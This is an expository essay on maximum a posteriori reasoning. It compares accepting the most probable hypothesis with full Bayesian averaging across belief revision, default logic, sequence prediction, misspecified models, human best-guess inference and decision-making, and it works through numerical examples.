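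She might try using different thresholds for different kinds of sentence, such as 2/3 for "this ticket will win" and 0.85 for "this ticket will lose". That solves the first problem but creates another. Suppose tickets 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of winning. If she learns that ticket 3 has won, she will accept that ticket 2 has lost. If she learns that ticket 3 has lost, the chance of ticket 1 rises to 0.75, so she will accept that ticket 1 has won and therefore that ticket 2 has lost. She will accept that ticket 2 has lost whatever she learns about ticket 3, yet she doesn't accept it now, because its probability of 0.8 is below the threshold of 0.85. Lin and Kelly prove that if there are three or more tickets, every combination of thresholds below 1 leads to at least one of these two problems. MAP avoids the first problem because it obeys Cautious Monotony and the second because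 it obeys Or.

A reasoner who learns E can update in two ways. She can revise her accepted beliefs directly, using a method that operates only on beliefs, or she can first update her probabilities by Bayes' theorem and then decide again what to accept. Her acceptance rule *tracks conditioning* if the two methods always lead to the same beliefs. She could then set the probabilities aside and reason with her beliefs alone.

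The best-known theory of how to revise beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Two of its axioms matter here:

- Inclusion: everything she believes after learning E already followed from her old beliefs together with E.
- Preservation: if E is consistent with her old beliefs, she keeps them all.

Preservation is Rational Monotony applied to a reasoner's starting beliefs. Lin and Kelly prove that, for a question with at least three possible answers, no acceptance rule can track conditioning and satisfy both axioms if it also meets four conditions, which they think any sensible rule should meet:

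1. It never accepts a contradiction.
2. It is not too sceptical. For each answer, there is a whole region of probability distributions, and not just a line or some scattered points, in which the reasoner accepts that answer.
3. It is not too opinionated. There is also a region in which the strongest thing she accepts leaves two or more answers open.
4. If she accepts an answer, she would still accept it if her probabilities moved straight towards certainty in that answer.

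An example with three answers, A, B and C, illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose that when only two answers remain, the reasoner accepts the more probable one if the odds in its favour are at least 3 to 1, and otherwise suspends judgement. Suppose also that her probabilities for A, B and C are in the ratio 16:14:5, or roughly 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14.

If she learns that B is false, the odds of A to C are 3.2 to 1, so she accepts A. By Inclusion, A must follow from her old beliefs together with "not B", so her old beliefs ruled out C.

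If she learns instead that A is false, the odds of B to C are 2.8 to 1, so she suspends judgement. If her old beliefs had left B open, "not A" would have been consistent with them, and by Preservation she would have kept her rejection of C and accepted B. Since she doesn't accept B, her old beliefs must have ruled out B as well as C, so she must have accepted A from the start.

Now suppose she learns only that C is false. This is consistent with A, so by Preservation she still accepts A. But the odds of A to B are 16 to 14, well below the 3 to 1 she requires.

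The same argument works for any odds above 1 to 1, because we can always choose a probability for C such that A is just over three times as probable as C and B is just under. She can therefore suspend judgement between A and B only if they are equally probable. If she had different standards for different pairs of answers, she might suspend judgement at odds other than 1 to 1, but still only at one exact value. Lin and Kelly extend the argument from pairs of answers to the whole space of distributions and conclude that the rule must be opinionated.

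Their theorem implies that MAP must fail at least one of their conditions, and it fails only the third. MAP tracks conditioning because learning E leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the surviving worlds unchanged. Its revised beliefs always come from the most probable worlds that satisfy E, so it satisfies Inclusion and Preservation, and the other AGM axioms too as long as E has a probability above zero. It never accepts a contradiction, it accepts each answer in a region of its own, and moving towards certainty in the best answer keeps that answer best. But it leaves two answers open only when they tie for first place. If we draw the distributions over three answers as a triangle, the ties are line segments with no area, so MAP accepts a single answer at almost every point.

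Lin and Kelly would rather give up Preservation, and support this with a story about two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot has shown us car keys and a driving licence, so he probably owns one, and it is slightly more probable that Havit does than that neither does. We cautiously accept that one of the two owns a Ford. Then we learn that Nogot was only pretending to own one. This is consistent with our belief, since Havit might be the owner, but it removes our main reason for the belief. It seems right to drop the belief, which Preservation forbids.

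A MAP reasoner satisfies Preservation here, but that hardly counts in favor of MAP reasoning. Suppose the probabilities are 0.70 for Nogot, 0.16 for Havit and 0.14 for nobody. She has accepted outright that Nogot owns the Ford. The news contradicts that belief, so Preservation doesn't apply, and she moves to the next most probable answer. She now believes that Havit owns a Ford, a hypothesis with probability 0.16/0.30, or about 0.53, even though she has no evidence about Havit.

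Lin and Kelly's own proposal, the odds-threshold rule, tracks conditioning and obeys And, Or, Cut and Cautious Monotony, but not Preservation. They also report Hannes Leitgeb's result that a sensible rule can satisfy the AGM axioms if it has to meet only half of the tracking requirement, namely that updating the probabilities first must never give weaker beliefs than revising directly.

### Should we want Cut and Cautious Monotony?

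Kido anticipates the criticism that threshold entailment is a poor account of default reasoning because it lacks these two rules. He cites Dov Gabbay, who held on intuitive grounds that any such account should satisfy at least Cut, Cautious Monotony and the rule that every premise supports itself. Kido answers that Cut is unintuitive when we use it repeatedly. Suppose a runner clears the first hurdle with probability 0.9, and each later hurdle with probability 0.9 if she has cleared all those before it. A reasoner who accepts conclusions with probability at least 0.9 and applies Cut repeatedly would accept that the runner clears the tenth hurdle, although the probability of this is only about 0.35.

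Kido also argues more generally that Cut and Cautious Monotony are ideals only when one world is nearly certain, and not when several worlds have a real chance of being the actual one. His reason is that both rules hold for MAP entailment, which he derives by assuming that one world is nearly certain.

The special case is wider than he suggests. Suppose the peak mass m, given some premises, is at least the threshold, and the threshold is above one half. The threshold reasoner then accepts exactly what is true in the MAP world, as we saw earlier. If she adds one of her conclusions to the premises, the MAP world remains possible and its posterior probability cannot fall, so she still accepts the same things. Cut and Cautious Monotony therefore hold for those premises even well short of certainty, for example when m and the threshold are both 0.8. In Kido's two counterexamples, m is 0.60 and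 0.64.

Lin and Kelly defend the rules by arguing that without them there is little point in accepting anything. People form plain beliefs so that they can reason with them directly, without constantly going back to the probabilities. Someone who may lose a belief on learning one of its consequences cannot do that, and her beliefs are, in their words, "mere, epiphenomenal shadows" of her probabilities. Lin and Kelly's own rule also counts against Kido's general argument, since it satisfies both rules without requiring any world to be nearly certain.

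Which side is right seems to depend on whether the reasoner keeps her probabilities. If she does, she can recalculate after each piece of news, so breaking Cut does her no harm. The MAP reasoner discards hers, so she needs rules that work on beliefs alone. But she can follow those rules and still start from a belief that is probably false. On a course of 22 hurdles, the runner clears them all with probability 0.9²², or 0.098, and falls at the first with probability 0.1. Every other outcome is less probable, so the MAP reasoner concludes, without breaking any of the rules, that the runner will fall at the first hurdle, which is 90% likely to be false.

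### When uncertainties add up

The philosopher Ernest Adams gave defaults a probabilistic reading that preserves And, Or, Cut and Cautious Monotony. He read α ⇒ β as "β is highly probable given α" and held that premises entail a conclusion if we can make the conclusion as probable as we like by making the premises probable enough. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that whenever each premise has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has one of at least 1 − ε. (All the antecedents, the sentences to the left of the arrows, must have probabilities above zero.) For finite sets of defaults, the valid rules are those of preferential consequence, often called System P, which include these four but not Rational Monotony.

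Adams also proved a bound that applies at ordinary probabilities. The uncertainty of a default is 1 minus its conditional probability. In System P, the uncertainty of a conclusion is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises used to derive it. For example, in the And rule, "β and γ" is false only if β is false or γ is false, so the probability that it is false is at most the probability that β is false plus the probability that γ is false.

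In both of Kido's examples, each of the two premises has an uncertainty of 0.2, so by the bound the conclusion's probability must be at least 0.6. The actual probabilities are 0.75 and 0.64. For the twenty trains, the uncertainties sum to 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. If each train were on time with probability 0.999, then by the bound all twenty would be on time with probability at least 0.98.

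Makinson prefers the bound to the near-certainty standard, which he thinks restores And without limit and so brings back the lottery paradox. He describes And as a "lossy" rule, like image compression. Each use may lower the conclusion's probability, but the loss is limited, and we can tolerate it if we start from very probable premises and don't use the rule too often. Monotony has no such limit, because a single badly chosen extra premise can reduce a conclusion's probability to zero unless the conclusion was certain.

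Rational Monotony can be almost as destructive at a threshold. Suppose that 90% of the birds on an island fly and that 11% have black and white feathers, including all the ones that don't fly. With a threshold of 0.9, we accept that a bird from the island flies. The probability that it isn't black and white is only 0.89, so we don't accept that. By Rational Monotony, we should then accept that a black and white bird from the island flies, but only one in eleven does.

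The MAP reasoner avoids this problem. In her most probable world, the bird flies and is not black and white. Rational Monotony does not apply because the new information contradicts what she expected. When she learns that the bird is black and white, she concludes that it doesn't fly.

Lehmann and Magidor show how to turn ranks into the high probabilities that Adams's standard requires. They give each rank a total probability of ε times that of the rank above and let ε shrink towards zero. The probability of every conclusion of the ranked model then approaches 1. Big-stepped probabilities don't require a limit, but they guarantee only that each conclusion has a probability of more than one half. The probabilities in the train and lottery examples don't fall so steeply.

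### Simulations of four default systems

Paul Thorn and Gerhard Schurz used computer simulations to test how well four systems of default reasoning work at ordinary high probabilities. These systems draw conclusions from only a few defaults, whereas a MAP reasoner knows the probability of every world. The simulations did not test MAP inference, so the results are evidence about whether rules of the kind MAP obeys are useful, but not about how accurate MAP is.

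The four systems are ordered so that each allows every conclusion of the one before it and more. The first two, Systems O and P, don't allow us to infer that male birds fly from the premise that birds fly, because male birds might be an exception. System Z, proposed by Judea Pearl in 1990 and equivalent to Lehmann and Magidor's "rational closure", allows this inference as long as nothing in the list of defaults suggests an exception. It treats every world as being as normal as the defaults permit.

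System Z ranks worlds by first sorting the defaults into layers. Suppose the defaults are "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly". A default goes into the first layer if some world makes both of its parts true without violating any default on the list. "Birds fly" qualifies because of ordinary flying birds. The two penguin defaults do not, since any penguin violates at least one of the three. We then set the first layer aside and repeat the test, which puts both penguin defaults in the second layer. Worlds that violate nothing rank best, and the others are ranked by the highest layer they violate, with higher layers ranking worse. A penguin that is a flightless bird violates only the first layer, while a flying penguin violates the second. It follows that penguins don't fly and that male birds do.

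System QC ("quasi-classical") treats defaults as classical "if–then" sentences with no exceptions, so the same list implies that penguins both fly and don't fly.

Schurz and Thorn (2012), in *Reward versus risk in uncertain inference*, reported that System Z gave the best balance between informative true conclusions and false or uninformative ones. Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, examined whether this result depends on how orderly the world is. They measured orderliness by entropy, which in their set-up is 4 if all possible worlds are equally probable and 0 if one is certain.

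Each simulation had four yes-or-no variables and therefore sixteen worlds, to which the program assigned random probabilities at a chosen level of entropy. It then picked three defaults at random from those with a probability of at least 0.9 and gave them to each system as premises. The possible conclusions came from a set of 464 conditionals. For every conclusion C ⇒ D, the program calculated a lower bound r on its probability. For System O, r was the probability of the least probable premise used. For the others, it was 1 minus the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This bound is guaranteed for System P, but for Z and QC the true probability may be lower.

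Thorn and Schurz scored each conclusion in three ways, where p is the true probability of D given C:

- The closeness score is 1/3 − |r − p|. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so guessing scores about zero.
- The penalty score is r if the bound is correct, and p − r, which is negative, if the bound is too high.
- The expected utility score comes from betting. The reasoner is offered a bet that pays $1 if D is true, at a random price between $0 and $1, and buys it if the price is below r. If C is false, she gets her money back. Her average gain is p(C) × (pr − r²/2).

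The table gives the averages per simulation, over a thousand simulations, at an entropy of 3. Random probabilities without any control had an average entropy of about 2.9, so 3 is a fairly typical level.

| | System O | Added by P | Added by Z | Added by QC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 3.12 | 0.2 | 23.2 | 20.9 |
| Bounds that were too high | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 20.2 |
| Closeness score | 1.04 | 0.06 | 4.44 | −3.62 |
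| Penalty score | 2.94 | 0.17 | 3.7 | −9.9 |
| Expected utility | 0.469 | 0.033 | 1.29 | −0.025 |

System P adds hardly anything to System O in these conditions. System Z adds a great deal, and its additions score well on all three measures even though more than two thirds of their bounds are too high. Many of those bounds are only slightly too high. The bounds that Z adds differ from the true probability by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.51 for those that QC adds.

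As entropy falls, System Z's additions become less accurate. Their total closeness score is negative at entropies of 1 and below, and their penalty score is negative at 1.5 and below. But their expected utility keeps rising, from 1.29 at an entropy of 3 to 3.68 at 0.5. Thorn and Schurz attribute the difference to how often each conclusion applies. If birds fly but male birds don't, male birds must be a small share of all birds. The mistaken conclusion that male birds fly then seldom applies, so bets on it lose little.

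MAP should respond to entropy differently from System Z, because its strongest guarantees cover the worlds in which System Z is least accurate. The peak mass is always at least 2^(−H), where H is the entropy. At an entropy of 0.5 it is at least 0.71, so a MAP reasoner's error about any sentence is at most 0.29 before she learns anything new. At the same entropy, System Z's additional bounds are off by about 0.39 on average.

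The earlier *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems* (Thorn and Schurz, 2013) introduced the expected utility score to give System QC a fairer chance. It varied the number of premises from one to four and their minimum probability from 0.5 to 0.9999. QC's additional conclusions often had a positive expected utility, but their utility per conclusion was lower than that of three methods that assigned bounds without using the premises. System Z's additional conclusions did better than all three. Thorn and Schurz think that if a better system exists, it is probably somewhat bolder than Z but much less bold than QC.

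## Predicting from the best hypothesis

Someone who makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly can learn from the results. Each observation changes the posterior, which can change both the posterior average and the MAP hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, both methods eventually predict well, but MAP can make far more errors before it does.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose observations arrive one at a time, and before each one the reasoner assigns a probability to every possible outcome. We measure her error by squaring the difference between her probability for each outcome and its probability under the true hypothesis, then adding up the squares. If the true probability of rain is 0.7 and she says 0.5, she is off by 0.2 on both rain and no rain, so her error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

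Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a reasoner who predicts with the posterior average has a finite expected total error, even over an endless sequence. It is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives the conditions: each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, the hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every hypothesis has a prior above zero, and one of them is true. The observations need not be independent of each other.

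In the proof, the probability that the posterior average gives to a whole sequence is a sum over hypotheses, and one term is w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives to that sequence. The average therefore never gives a sequence less than w times its true probability. A sequence's probability is the product of the predictions at each step, so the logarithms of the true prediction divided by the average's prediction add up to at most ln(1/w). The expected logarithm at each step is at least as large as the squared error, so the squared errors also add up to at most ln(1/w).

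Poland and Hutter prove bounds for MAP too. They study minimum description length (MDL) prediction, which chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Describing a hypothesis with prior w takes log₂(1/w) bits, and describing data to which it gives probability p takes another log₂(1/p) bits. The total is therefore smallest for the hypothesis with the largest product of prior and likelihood, which is the MAP hypothesis.

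The MAP reasoner can predict in two ways. In the static version, which she has used until now, she finds the MAP hypothesis for the data so far and uses its prediction. Poland and Hutter point out that much of machine learning works roughly like this, since a programmer who trains a neural network with a penalty for complexity then predicts from that one network. In the dynamic version, she imagines each possible next outcome, finds the best hypothesis for the data with that outcome added, and compares the scores. The scores may not sum to 1, so she rescales them.

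| Method | Bound on expected total squared error | Value when w = 2⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic MAP, rescaled | 1/w + ln(1/w) | about 1.05 million |
| Static MAP | 21/w | about 22 million |

A prior of 2⁻²⁰ is not especially low. Any hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe has this prior, and 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. For a hypothesis of 100 bits, the bound for the posterior average rises to 69, while 1/w rises to about 10³⁰.

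### A switch that never fails

These figures are upper limits, so MAP might do much better in practice, but Poland and Hutter give an example in which it does not. A light switch will either work forever or fail permanently at one of its first 1,048,575 presses. These 2²⁰ hypotheses are all equally probable beforehand. In fact, the switch never fails.

Before each press, one remaining hypothesis fits "it will fail now" and the others fit "it will work". All have the same score, and the dynamic version counts only the best hypothesis for each outcome, so it gives each outcome a probability of one half. This adds an error of 0.5 at every press until only one hypothesis remains, for a total of 524,287.5.

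The static version can do even worse. If, to avoid ties, we make earlier failures very slightly more probable than later ones, the MAP hypothesis before each press is that the switch will fail at that press. The reasoner predicts failure with certainty more than a million times in a row and is wrong every time. Someone who averages over the hypotheses initially gives failure a probability of about one in a million. Her probability rises as hypotheses are ruled out, but reaches one half only before the last press at which the switch could fail, and her total error is about 1.3.

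The proof for the posterior average does not work for static MAP. The MAP reasoner keeps changing the hypothesis she predicts from, so the product of her predictions is not the probability that any single hypothesis assigns to the whole sequence.

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, explains the difference between MAP and averaging for hypotheses that predict every outcome with certainty. MAP uses the hypothesis with the highest prior until it makes a mistake, then moves to the next, so it can make m − 1 mistakes if the true hypothesis is number m in the order. Averaging works like a weighted vote. Each time the majority is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight drop out, so averaging makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With 2²⁰ equally probable hypotheses, that is at most 20 mistakes.

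*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies the bound for averaging to a list of all computable hypotheses, where each hypothesis's prior depends on the length of its shortest program. If a program of K bits generates the sequence, the probabilities that the average assigns to wrong outcomes add up to at most K ln 2 over the whole sequence.

The bound of ln(1/w) is on the expected total, so the total for an unlucky sequence can exceed it. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) notes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most ln(1/w)/δ, and proves a tighter bound. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.01, even the simpler bound is 1,386, far below a million.

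### When MAP does nearly as well

MAP does this badly only when there are many rival hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the reasoner considers only this hypothesis, with prior 2⁻²⁰, and the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Each toss multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by about 1.02 on average, so it takes roughly 690 tosses for the two to become equally probable and another 230 or so for the true one to reach a posterior of 0.99. Until they are equally probable, both MAP and averaging give heads a probability close to one half. The expected total error is just under 14 for averaging and about 15 for MAP.

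Even a very large total error can be harmless if it builds up slowly enough. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the hypotheses are a fair coin and N biased ones whose chances of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2, all with the same prior. The squared errors in MAP's probability for heads add up to at least (N − 4)/84, which is about 12,500 when w = 2⁻²⁰. But the error on the nth toss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. Reaching the full amount would take on the order of 2 to the power of a million tosses. Poland and Hutter call this behaviour tolerable in practice, unlike that in the switch example, where the error stays large for a million steps.

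*On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* confirms that a total error of order 1/w is possible even for hypotheses about a single coin. But Poland and Hutter cite later proofs that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, the error at each step falls quickly if the priors decrease fast enough along the list. They leave open whether a similar result holds for dependent observations.

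### Predictions can settle when the hypothesis doesn't

If the true hypothesis is on the list, MAP's predictions become accurate given enough data. Hutter proves a strong form of this result. With probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that the MAP hypothesis and the true hypothesis assign to any event, over the entire future, shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, but it gives no rate of convergence.

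The reasoner may still never find the true hypothesis. In an example from Poland and Hutter, a process always produces 0, and the hypothesis that it always will has prior 1/8. The only rival, with prior 7/8, assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 on the first step, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. As the zeros continue, the rival's posterior falls towards about 0.67 but no further, so it remains the MAP hypothesis forever. But by the eleventh step it assigns a probability of only about 0.0005 to a 1, so the mistake hardly affects predictions.

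The peak mass m in this example stays near 0.67, so our general bound allows an error of 0.33. The actual error goes to zero because the two hypotheses' predictions about what happens next converge. A high peak mass is therefore sufficient for accurate MAP predictions, but not necessary.

The MAP hypothesis can also switch forever between two hypotheses whose predictions become more and more alike. Poland and Hutter prove that this has probability zero if, under every hypothesis, the observations are independent and no possible outcome has a probability below some fixed positive minimum. If the observations also all have the same distribution, the reasoner eventually settles on the true hypothesis.

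### When no hypothesis is true

All of these guarantees assume that the true distribution is one of the hypotheses. Hutter says it is an exaggeration to claim, as is common, that MDL works without this assumption while Bayesian averaging needs it. He writes that MDL can be used when the assumption fails, but that it works well only if the true distribution is at least close to one of the hypotheses.

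*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) shows how badly things can go otherwise. To illustrate its construction, suppose an editor wants to find the best forecaster on an endless list, using their past answers to yes-or-no questions. The first forecaster is wrong 20% of the time. All the others know the answers to easy questions and toss a coin for hard ones, so if 70% of the questions are hard, each of them is wrong 35% of the time.

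Each of the editor's hypotheses is that a particular forecaster is wrong at a fixed rate, whatever the question. This is almost right for the first forecaster. But the other forecasters all agree on easy questions, and the editor can use their agreement to tell when the first one has made a mistake. His errors are therefore not independent of everything else the editor can see.

After 100,000 questions, the first forecaster has made about 20,000 mistakes. Under the hypothesis that he is wrong 20% of the time, the probability of his exact record is about 2⁻⁷²¹⁹³. The probability that a given coin-tosser has guessed all 70,000 hard questions correctly is 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, so in an endless list, someone among roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ will have done it. If the priors fall slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/k for forecaster k, this coin-tosser's prior is around 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, and his perfect record has a likelihood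 close to 1. His posterior is therefore higher than the first forecaster's, and the editor chooses him even though he will be wrong on 35% of future questions.

More data do not help, because the lucky forecaster soon makes mistakes, but by then another forecaster further down the list has a perfect record. Grünwald and Langford prove that when the best classifier (a rule that, like each forecaster, assigns one of two labels) is wrong 20% of the time, MAP's error rate can stay at nearly 36% no matter how much data it gets.

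The result depends on the prior. Grünwald and Langford explain in the 2004 version of their paper that the possible gap shrinks if the priors fall faster. With priors proportional to 1/k², their construction can no longer mislead someone whose best forecaster is right 80% of the time, but it still can if the forecaster is right 95% of the time.

Averaging does not solve the problem. In the same setting, Grünwald and Langford prove that the full Bayesian classifier can have an error rate of nearly 26%, and they suspect that the true limit is the same as for MAP. But averaging keeps one guarantee even when no hypothesis on the list is true. Suppose we score each prediction by its logarithmic loss, ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened. Over any sequence, the average's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most ln(1/w), where w is now that hypothesis's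 prior. The earlier proof still works, because it uses only the fact that the hypothesis is one term in the sum. Static MAP has no such guarantee. If a coin is either fair or certain to land tails, with equal priors, then after one tail the MAP reasoner gives heads probability zero, and her loss becomes infinite as soon as heads comes up.

A different rule does find the best forecaster. It adds a penalty to each forecaster's observed error rate and picks the lowest total. For n questions and a prior P, the penalty is the square root of (ln(1/P) + ln n)/(2n). The lucky coin-tosser's total is 0 + 0.49, and the first forecaster's is about 0.20 + 0.01. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule always approaches the best available error rate. It succeeds where MAP fails because it weighs the prior directly against the number of mistakes, whereas MAP first uses a false assumption to turn the mistakes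 into a probability.

MAP and averaging also find the best classifier eventually if the list is finite, but this may take a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to simulated data. About half of the points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the rest were scattered evenly from left to right with random vertical noise around zero. The list included the best curve, a flat line, but every hypothesis wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, the posterior favoured complicated curves that predicted poorly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), which looked the easiest to fit, Bayesian inference worked very well.

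They call the cause hypercompression. The posterior concentrates on hypotheses that are each far from the truth, although their average is much closer to it, at least by the logarithmic score. This is especially bad for MAP, which keeps only one of those hypotheses and so loses the benefit of averaging. To correct for this, they raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior, which gives the data less weight. Their SafeBayesian method chooses η by checking how well different values would have predicted the data so far, and in this example it chose about 0.4. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports that the same kind of correction should work for MDL methods in general.

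### Passing a best guess down the line

People often use the answer to one uncertain question as evidence about another. A MAP reasoner who does this treats her best guess as a fact and leaves her uncertainty about it out of the rest of her calculation.

Suppose Maya wants to know whether a factory has won a large order, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it has. The factory would run a night shift on 90% of nights if it had the order and on 10% if it didn't. A neighbour, who is right about night shifts 70% of the time, tells her that there was one last night. Maya's inference has two stages, from the neighbour's report to the shift and from the shift to the order.

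After the report, the probability that there was a shift is 0.7. If Maya treats the shift as a fact, the probability of the order becomes 0.9. The full calculation also includes the possibility that the neighbour was wrong:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The error grows with repetition. If the neighbour also reports a shift on a second night, and his mistakes on different nights are independent, Maya's probability rises to 0.99, while the correct probability is 0.79.

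Relying on best guesses can even make Maya judge the order likely when it is unlikely, because once she accepts a report she ignores how reliable it was. Suppose that on two nights an inattentive witness, who is right 60% of the time, reports a shift. On the third night a careful witness, who is right 95% of the time, reports that the factory was dark. If Maya takes all three reports at face value, she counts two nights with a shift and one without, and gives the order a probability of 0.9. Given how reliable the witnesses are, each of the first two reports should multiply the odds by only 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4, while the third should divide them by 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1, which makes the correct probability 0.24.

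Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, proposed that people reason as Maya does. Psychologists were becoming interested in such chains of inference at the time. Schum (1973), introducing a journal issue on the subject, described many important inference tasks as long chains of events linking what we observe to the hypotheses we care about. One model in the issue showed how complex the relations between the links can be, which helps explain why someone might prefer to settle each link before moving to the next. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) applied the same approach to the work of military analysts.

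### Experiments with uncertain categories

Later experiments tested the idea with objects that could belong to more than one category. Suppose a car is a Nissan with probability 0.7 and a Hyundai with probability 0.3, and someone has to predict whether it has a certain feature. If 80% of Nissans and 10% of Hyundais have it, the correct probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If 90% of Hyundais have it instead of 10%, the correct probability rises to 0.83. Someone who considers only the more likely make will say 0.8 in both cases.

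Experimenters can therefore change the less likely category and see whether people's predictions change. Murphy and Ross did this in 1994, and the change generally made no difference, according to *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross, 2012). Other studies used stories instead of artificial categories. In one, a man approaching a house was probably an estate agent but might have been a burglar, and people tended to predict his behaviour as if he could not be a burglar.

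In the first of four experiments in *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy emphasised that the object might belong to either category, and people still used only one. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people had not noticed the uncertainty.

This method takes the absence of a difference as evidence, but an experiment can fail to find a difference for other reasons. Murphy and Ross's *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* therefore used a task in which each answer showed whether the person had used one category or several. The results were more mixed. People did use several categories when the most likely one left the prediction ambiguous, which suggests that they look further when their best guess doesn't give them an answer.

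In the five experiments by Murphy, Chen and Ross, which used simple artificial categories, most participants relied on the most likely category, but a group consistently combined information from all the categories in the Bayesian way. People are evidently capable of using the correct method. *Reasoning with uncertain categories* also cites evidence that people roughly follow the rule for combining probabilities in some settings where the experimenter asks them to estimate each part of it. Many people who can do the calculation apparently don't think to do it when asked only for a prediction.

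### Committing to what we see

Best guesses may also affect perception. In some experiments, people watch a cloud of moving dots and say whether the motion is clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. They then estimate its exact direction, and their estimates tend to lie too far from the line, on the side they chose.

Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli explained this by supposing that people treat their first answer as certain when they make the second. For example, suppose someone's posterior for the direction is bell-shaped, centred 2° clockwise of the line, with a standard deviation of 4°. The probability that the motion is clockwise is 0.69, and her best estimate from the full posterior is 2° clockwise. If she decides on "clockwise" and rules out all anticlockwise directions, her estimate becomes the mean of the remaining distribution, which is 4° clockwise.

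*Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* describes this effect as part of a wider pattern in which one judgement influences later judgements about the same evidence. An estimate of 4° is consistent with having said "clockwise", but is less accurate on average than an estimate of 2°.

Qiu, Luu and Stocker (2020), in *Benefits of commitment in hierarchical inference*, asked whether such commitment has any advantage. They used computer simulations to compare it with full Bayesian inference and found that it made estimates less accurate overall, but more accurate in cases where the first judgement was likely to be right. The dots illustrate both effects:

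| | Expected squared error, full posterior | Expected squared error, after committing |
|---|---|---|
| Motion really is clockwise (probability 0.69) | 12 | 8 |
| Motion is anticlockwise (probability 0.31) | 25 | 48 |
| Overall | 16 | 20 |

They also found that commitment helps much more when noise enters after the first judgement, for instance because memory fades. Suppose a lookout identifies the colour of a ship's light correctly 95% of the time, but by morning there is a 30% chance that her memory has swapped red and green. If she relies on her memory, she will be right 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of the time. If she wrote down the colour when she saw the light and sticks to it, she will be right 95% of the time.

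This is a good argument for recording an early judgement, since a simple category is easier to preserve than a detailed impression, but a weaker one for treating that judgement as certain. A lookout who wrote "red, 95% sure" would be just as protected against forgetting, and she could still change her mind if the harbour master told her that no ship with a red light had passed. Treating the judgement as certain helps someone who can't reliably record her uncertainty, and the brain may well have this limitation.

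Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, studied a less drastic form of the same problem, in which the brain counts a belief twice but doesn't have to discard any hypothesis completely. When people judge a series of images, the early images influence them most in some experiments and the late ones in others. In their model, the brain uses its current belief to interpret each new image, then uses that interpretation as evidence for the belief. It corrects only partly for this circularity, so it gives too much weight to images that agree with what it already believes, and early images gain influence. The model predicts that the bias should depend on whether the difficulty lies in seeing each image clearly or in inferring the category from the images, and their observers' biases changed accordingly.

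Biases like these do not by themselves show that people reason from a single hypothesis. *Hierarchical inference as a source of human biases* argues that many of them come instead from a thorough, demanding form of Bayesian inference that uses information which only seems irrelevant. The experiments with uncertain categories are more direct evidence of best-guess reasoning, because they test whether changing the less likely possibility changes the prediction.

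## Acting on the most probable hypothesis

Once a MAP reasoner has settled on a hypothesis, she can choose the act that would turn out best if that hypothesis were true. This makes decisions easier, because she has to work out the consequences of each act under only one hypothesis. A Bayesian works them out under every hypothesis and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The two often choose the same act, but when they don't, the MAP reasoner can lose a great deal, even if her hypothesis is very probable.

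Suppose a company has a rocket ready to launch, and the probability that it is sound is 0.9. Launching a sound rocket is worth +10, launching a faulty one is worth −500, and cancelling is worth 0. The MAP reasoner treats the rocket as sound, compares 10 with 0, and launches. The expected utility of launching is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−500) = −41

so the Bayesian cancels. "Sound" would still be the right answer if someone only wanted the rocket's condition named, under zero-one loss.

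Launching is worthwhile only if the probability that the rocket is sound exceeds 500/510, or about 0.98. If the loss from a failure were 50,000 instead of 500, the probability would have to exceed 0.9998. The MAP reasoner launches in both cases whenever the probability is above one half.

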